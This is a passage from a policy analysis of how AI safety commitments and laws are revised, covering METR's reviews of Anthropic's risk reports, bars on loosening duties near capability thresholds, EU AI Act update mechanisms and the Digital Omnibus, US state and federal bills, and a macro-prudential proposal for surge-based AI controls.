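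METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that outside reviewers will disagree with a company when they see reason to. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models as of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

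Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An outside body with a vote on revisions would face the same restriction on what it could publish, so the public would have to trust its judgment. That would still be better than trusting only the company that benefits from the change. To limit delays, the body could vote only on changes that weaken a duty.

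### A bar on loosening near a threshold

A stricter device would forbid a company to loosen a duty when one of its models is close to triggering it. None of the three companies appears to have such a bar, and Anthropic has made several revisions at awkward times:

| Date | Change | How close the threshold was |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer count under ASL-3 security | Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month |
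| February 24, 2026 | A higher AI-research threshold replaces the entry-level one | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called the old one increasingly hard to rule out |
| July 8, 2026 | Faster progress than without AI no longer counts if the overall pace is steady or slowing | METR thinks the models of a week later had plausibly crossed it |

This pattern does not prove bad faith. A company examines a duty most closely when it is about to apply, so honest corrections will also cluster near thresholds. METR's finding is uncertain, since Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The July change also did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met four months later. But an outsider looking only at the dates could not distinguish these corrections from a company changing a threshold to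 avoid meeting it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory to modify a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honor thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. A ban on loosening duties when a model is close to a threshold would make that preference a rule, but it would need a definition of "close." Google's framework already sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to signal that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future. A company could use this as its definition and agree not to loosen the related duties once a model reached the alert threshold.

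Karnofsky's objection to the old pause applies here too, because a company that wanted to stay free to revise would have a reason not to declare the alert. An outside reviewer could make that decision instead. The bar could also lock in a mistake, such as a security measure that turns out to make models easier to steal. One solution is to let the company correct the wording at once for future models but keep the old duty for any model already in training, unless an outside reviewer agrees that the old duty is harmful. The company could then fix its policy without using the revision to release the model that prompted it.

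## How legislators and regulators update public rules

Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy without outside agreement. A government usually has to pass a new law to change its rules, and the AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. Lawmakers who expect a rule to go out of date can let someone else change parts of it later, or set a date for reconsidering it. Much of the AI Act creates duties but leaves their operation to later rules, an approach described in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

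### Tools for changing a rule without a new law

| Tool | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | European Commission | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections | European Parliament or national governments |
| Guidelines | European Commission | Months, with no fixed limit | Nobody, but courts need not follow them |
| Code of practice | Outside experts draft it, the Commission assesses it | Nine months for the first one on AI models | Nobody, but companies can decline to sign |
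| Technical standard | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Usually years | National standards bodies, or the Commission by not recognizing it |
| Scheduled review | The Commission reports, lawmakers decide | One to four years, plus time to legislate | The Commission by proposing nothing, or lawmakers |
| Expiry date | Lawmakers, when they renew the rule or let it lapse | Fixed in advance | Anyone who can block the renewal |
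| Automatic adjustment | Lawmakers choose a formula, officials apply it | Weeks or months after the data change | Officials, if they may override the formula |

A delegated act is the EU's strongest tool because it changes the text of the law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out the current procedure. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months, reject the act, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 1.7-fold during a three-month review and 2.8-fold during a six-month one.

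EU treaties allow lawmakers to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III, for example, but only within the eight areas already listed there. Selling kitchen equipment is not one of them, so bringing the refund agent under Article 14 would take a new law.

Scheduled reviews can prepare such a law. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission checks every year whether Annex III or the list of banned practices needs amending. It must report by August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. Both reports recur every four years. Task length would grow about 4,000-fold in that time if it doubled every four months. The human-oversight duties have no yearly check, so their first full review could come 20 months after they start to apply. The Commission then has to propose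 amendments only "if necessary," and it decides whether they are.

An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews or replaces it. For example, FedRAMP's current rules end in December 2028. The AI Act's duties have no expiry date, and the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five-year terms that renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

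### The EU's unused power over its compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. This is worded as a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

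*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal note then listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51 in July. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have used its power to update the threshold.

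The delay may have done some good. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, the presumption would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the Commission would have had to make a case for designating each one.

Work on the other criteria for systemic risk was also a low priority in the internal note. A new compute threshold would be easier to adopt than new criteria, but it would still be based only on compute.

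### A code of practice in nine months

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice explains how they can do so. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,000 people and organizations. They started in September 2024 and finished on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the requirements took effect.

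Nine months is fast for a detailed technical document with so many contributors. It helped that the code is voluntary. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code calls for a review at least every two years, which is about six doublings at the four-month rate. The AI Office can encourage an earlier revision, and it has a reason to do so because the wiki incident didn't fit cleanly into any of the code's incident categories.

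The Digital Omnibus also simplified how the Commission approves a code. Previously, the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that a committee of member states votes on. The European Union removed this option because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now considers advice from a board of national representatives, assesses whether a code covers the relevant duties, and publishes its conclusion. This makes a revised code easier to adopt, but it also removes a vote that governments might have used to block a weaker code.

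### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Technical standards were supposed to do a similar job for high-risk systems. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. Most were still unfinished in October 2026, so providers have to interpret the duties themselves.

Lawmakers left the technical detail of the AI Act's high-risk duties to standards so that they would not have to keep amending the Act. The Digital Omnibus then amended it to postpone those duties, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

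Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to November 19, 2025. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April but were still arguing about which product laws the Act should cover, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Union published the final text on July 24, and it entered into force three days later. The process took 250 days, which is quick for an EU law, but it ended only six days before the old deadline. Providers of high-risk systems therefore could not be certain until the last week of July that their duties would be postponed.

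The Commission had proposed that the duties for Annex III systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and the duties for products twelve months after. The 2027 and 2028 dates were the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. Companies can plan for those, but the duties will now start on schedule even if the standards are late again.

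The Omnibus also responded to a harm that had spread since the Act was passed. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A system built for other purposes is also banned if it can foreseeably produce such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art, so the required protection can rise as filters improve, without another amendment. As is usual with open-ended standards, the burden of keeping track of the state of the art falls on the provider.

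A new annex lists the technologies that outside assessors can qualify to examine, and places agentic AI in the catch-all category "other emerging AI technologies." The Commission can revise this list by delegated act. The entry affects who may assess an agent but adds no duties for its provider.

### Update provisions in US laws and bills

California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its scope. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

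The department has to consider much the same questions that Bommasani and colleagues raised a few months before the law passed. They asked how early a developer can know that a threshold applies to it, how hard the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. A developer can know early whether it will meet a training compute threshold, but outsiders can check this only if they can monitor the data centers. Outside checks matter because companies may decide that a rule does not cover them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let the regulated organizations judge this for themselves, which was followed by widespread "null compliance".

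They recommended using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers to examine more closely. They considered test results and a model's actual impact more promising, though regulators would first need tests they could trust and better information on how people use models. They also warned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53 nevertheless includes a revenue threshold.

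The department's first recommendations are due within weeks. Anthropic's recent disclosure about training compute is relevant to them because SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold. If the legislature changes the definition during its 2027 session, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. The length of tasks AI can complete would have grown eightfold in the intervening year.

New York's RAISE Act gives a regulator a larger role. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that reports every year and can write regulations to carry out the law. The office can do this without waiting for a legislative session, but its regulations generally can't change a definition written into the statute.

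Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditors could give legislators better evidence about which duties companies find impossible or meaningless. But an audit measures a company against the existing law, so someone still has to judge whether the law regulates the right things.

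Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, pending in early December, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The regulator could then respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress to define it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

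### Thresholds that tighten when capability surges

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adjusting requirements to the speed of AI progress, using bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis as a model. When lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy, regulators can make banks hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. They release this buffer in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Under this arrangement, known as guided discretion, the regulator has to respond publicly to a standard measure of credit growth but keeps the final decision.

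In Mehta's version, the buffers are controls on the AI systems that laboratories use internally, such as network isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment and more frequent audits. They depend partly on a model's "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach. A and R are each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with C at 10^26, A at 0.5 and R at 0.1 scores 5 × 10^24. If its developer connects it to more internal systems and R rises to 0.4, the score quadruples without any further training, a change that a plain compute threshold would not detect.

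Two other scores cover how thoroughly experts have tested the model and how consistently it behaves under pressure. For the testing score, Mehta provisionally counts an hour of testing through an ordinary public interface as a fifth of an hour with full access to the model. A poorly tested or erratic model needs larger buffers.

A Capability Surge Index would then track how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important laboratories, along with benchmark trends and models that cross preset danger thresholds. Requirements would tighten when the index rose quickly and relax when progress slowed.

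Because A measures a model's autonomy against the leading system, it would stay the same if every laboratory doubled its models' autonomy in the same quarter. The main part of the index would not show the increase, though the benchmark trends might. An older model's score would also fall whenever a competitor released a more autonomous one, even though the older model was no safer than before.

Relaxing the controls is harder to justify for AI than for banks. A bank uses up its buffer in a crisis, but a slowdown in AI research does not make existing models less dangerous. Mehta argues for relaxing the controls mainly on the political ground that rules that visibly ease in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

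Mehta concedes that AI may change too fast for the kind of judgment bank supervisors exercise, and that the ratios could give false assurance. Banks normally get up to a year's notice before a buffer rises, but Mehta would measure surges over weeks or a few quarters. Mehta proposes exercises to test the system but reports no experiments.

Guided discretion could work without the formula. Lawmakers could require the Commission to publish a decision on its compute threshold each year, with reasons, in response to an agreed set of measurements. California already requires an annual recommendation but leaves the change to the legislature. The Commission can change its threshold itself but has no annual deadline for deciding. A rule that combined this power with an annual deadline would have forced the Commission to explain its inaction.

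### Legal certainty

Developers plan large training runs months ahead. If a regulator lowers a threshold partway through a run, the developer may acquire duties it would have needed to prepare for before starting. Regulators can reduce this problem by giving notice, changing thresholds gradually, or applying a new threshold only to runs that begin after it takes effect.

Exempting existing systems goes further and can remove much of a rule's protection. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the high-risk duties will not cover most systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their design changes significantly. The vendor of the office agent could launch a recruitment version in November 2027 and keep selling it to new customers without meeting Article 14. Most agents change too often to stay exempt for long, but the exemption would give vendors a reason to delay improvements that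 might end it, including better human oversight. Lawmakers could set a final compliance date for all systems, as they already have for those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

### Elected bodies and industry experts

Delegated acts, codes and standards all move decisions away from elected legislators. The safeguards for delegated acts are reasonably strong, because Parliament can reject one or revoke the Commission's power to adopt them. But these safeguards don't help when the Commission does not act. Parliament can call for an update to the compute threshold, for example, but it has no equally simple way to get one.

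Standards have weaker democratic checks. The experts who write them often work for companies that will have to follow them, since those companies have the technical knowledge and can afford to send staff to years of meetings. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in standard-setting, together with the discretion the Act gives providers, could weaken the constraints on agents. The Commission can decline to recognize a weak standard or, under certain conditions, write its own common specifications, but it needs its own experts to identify which standards are weak.

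Mehta proposes that an AI regulator's private meetings be disclosed, that its rule-making panels include outside groups, and that its officials observe a waiting period before joining a laboratory. The waiting period guards against officials favoring a future employer, but it may also deter the specialists a regulator most needs to hire.

### A small staff with a growing list of duties

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers over AI models began in August. That is about one person for each model that Epoch AI had found above the compute threshold by June 2025. Under the earlier forecast for the end of 2028, there would be three to eight models per person, though that forecast may be too high.

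The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's duties to include supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. When a national authority asks the office to look into one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The procedure for its investigations also needed further rules, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to one draft. Lawmakers answered the concern about staffing by promising the office "adequate resources," but they left the amount to the ordinary EU budget process.

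Frequent updates would add to this workload because each one needs evidence, consultation and drafting. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can help by alerting the AI Office to risky models that fall below the threshold. Lawmakers could also limit yearly updates to the few parts of a rule that go out of date fastest, such as numerical thresholds and lists of tests, and leave the rest for the longer reviews.

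### Updates that weaken a rule

Officials who can update a rule can also relax it, as France and Germany wanted for the compute threshold. The Omnibus replaced the duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy with a duty to support the development of that literacy, and states that nobody has to guarantee a particular level. The European Union says the old duty burdened small companies and did not suit every organization. That may be true, but employers can now comply with much less training.

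One safeguard is to require that updates not lower protection. The Omnibus, for example, lets the Commission switch off some of the Act's requirements for products that other EU laws already cover, but only if this does not reduce the overall level of protection. Article 51(3) has no such condition, so the Commission could raise the compute threshold without showing that the models this would free from scrutiny are safe.

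Mehta recommends that a regulator's mandate expire unless the legislature periodically renews it. This is meant to protect against a regulator that abuses its powers, for example by using safety reports to spy on companies or punish those out of political favor. But opponents of a good rule could then defeat it just by delaying the vote. EU law handles this better for delegated acts, because those already in force remain valid if Parliament withdraws the Commission's power to adopt them.

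Lawmakers could also make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The Commission might lower a threshold under the present procedure, in which Parliament can object, but need Parliament to vote in favor before raising one. The right procedure would not always be obvious. A delegated act that raised the compute threshold to 10^26 and added a test of hacking ability would exempt some models and bring in others that were not covered before, so someone would have to estimate the net effect to decide which procedure applied.
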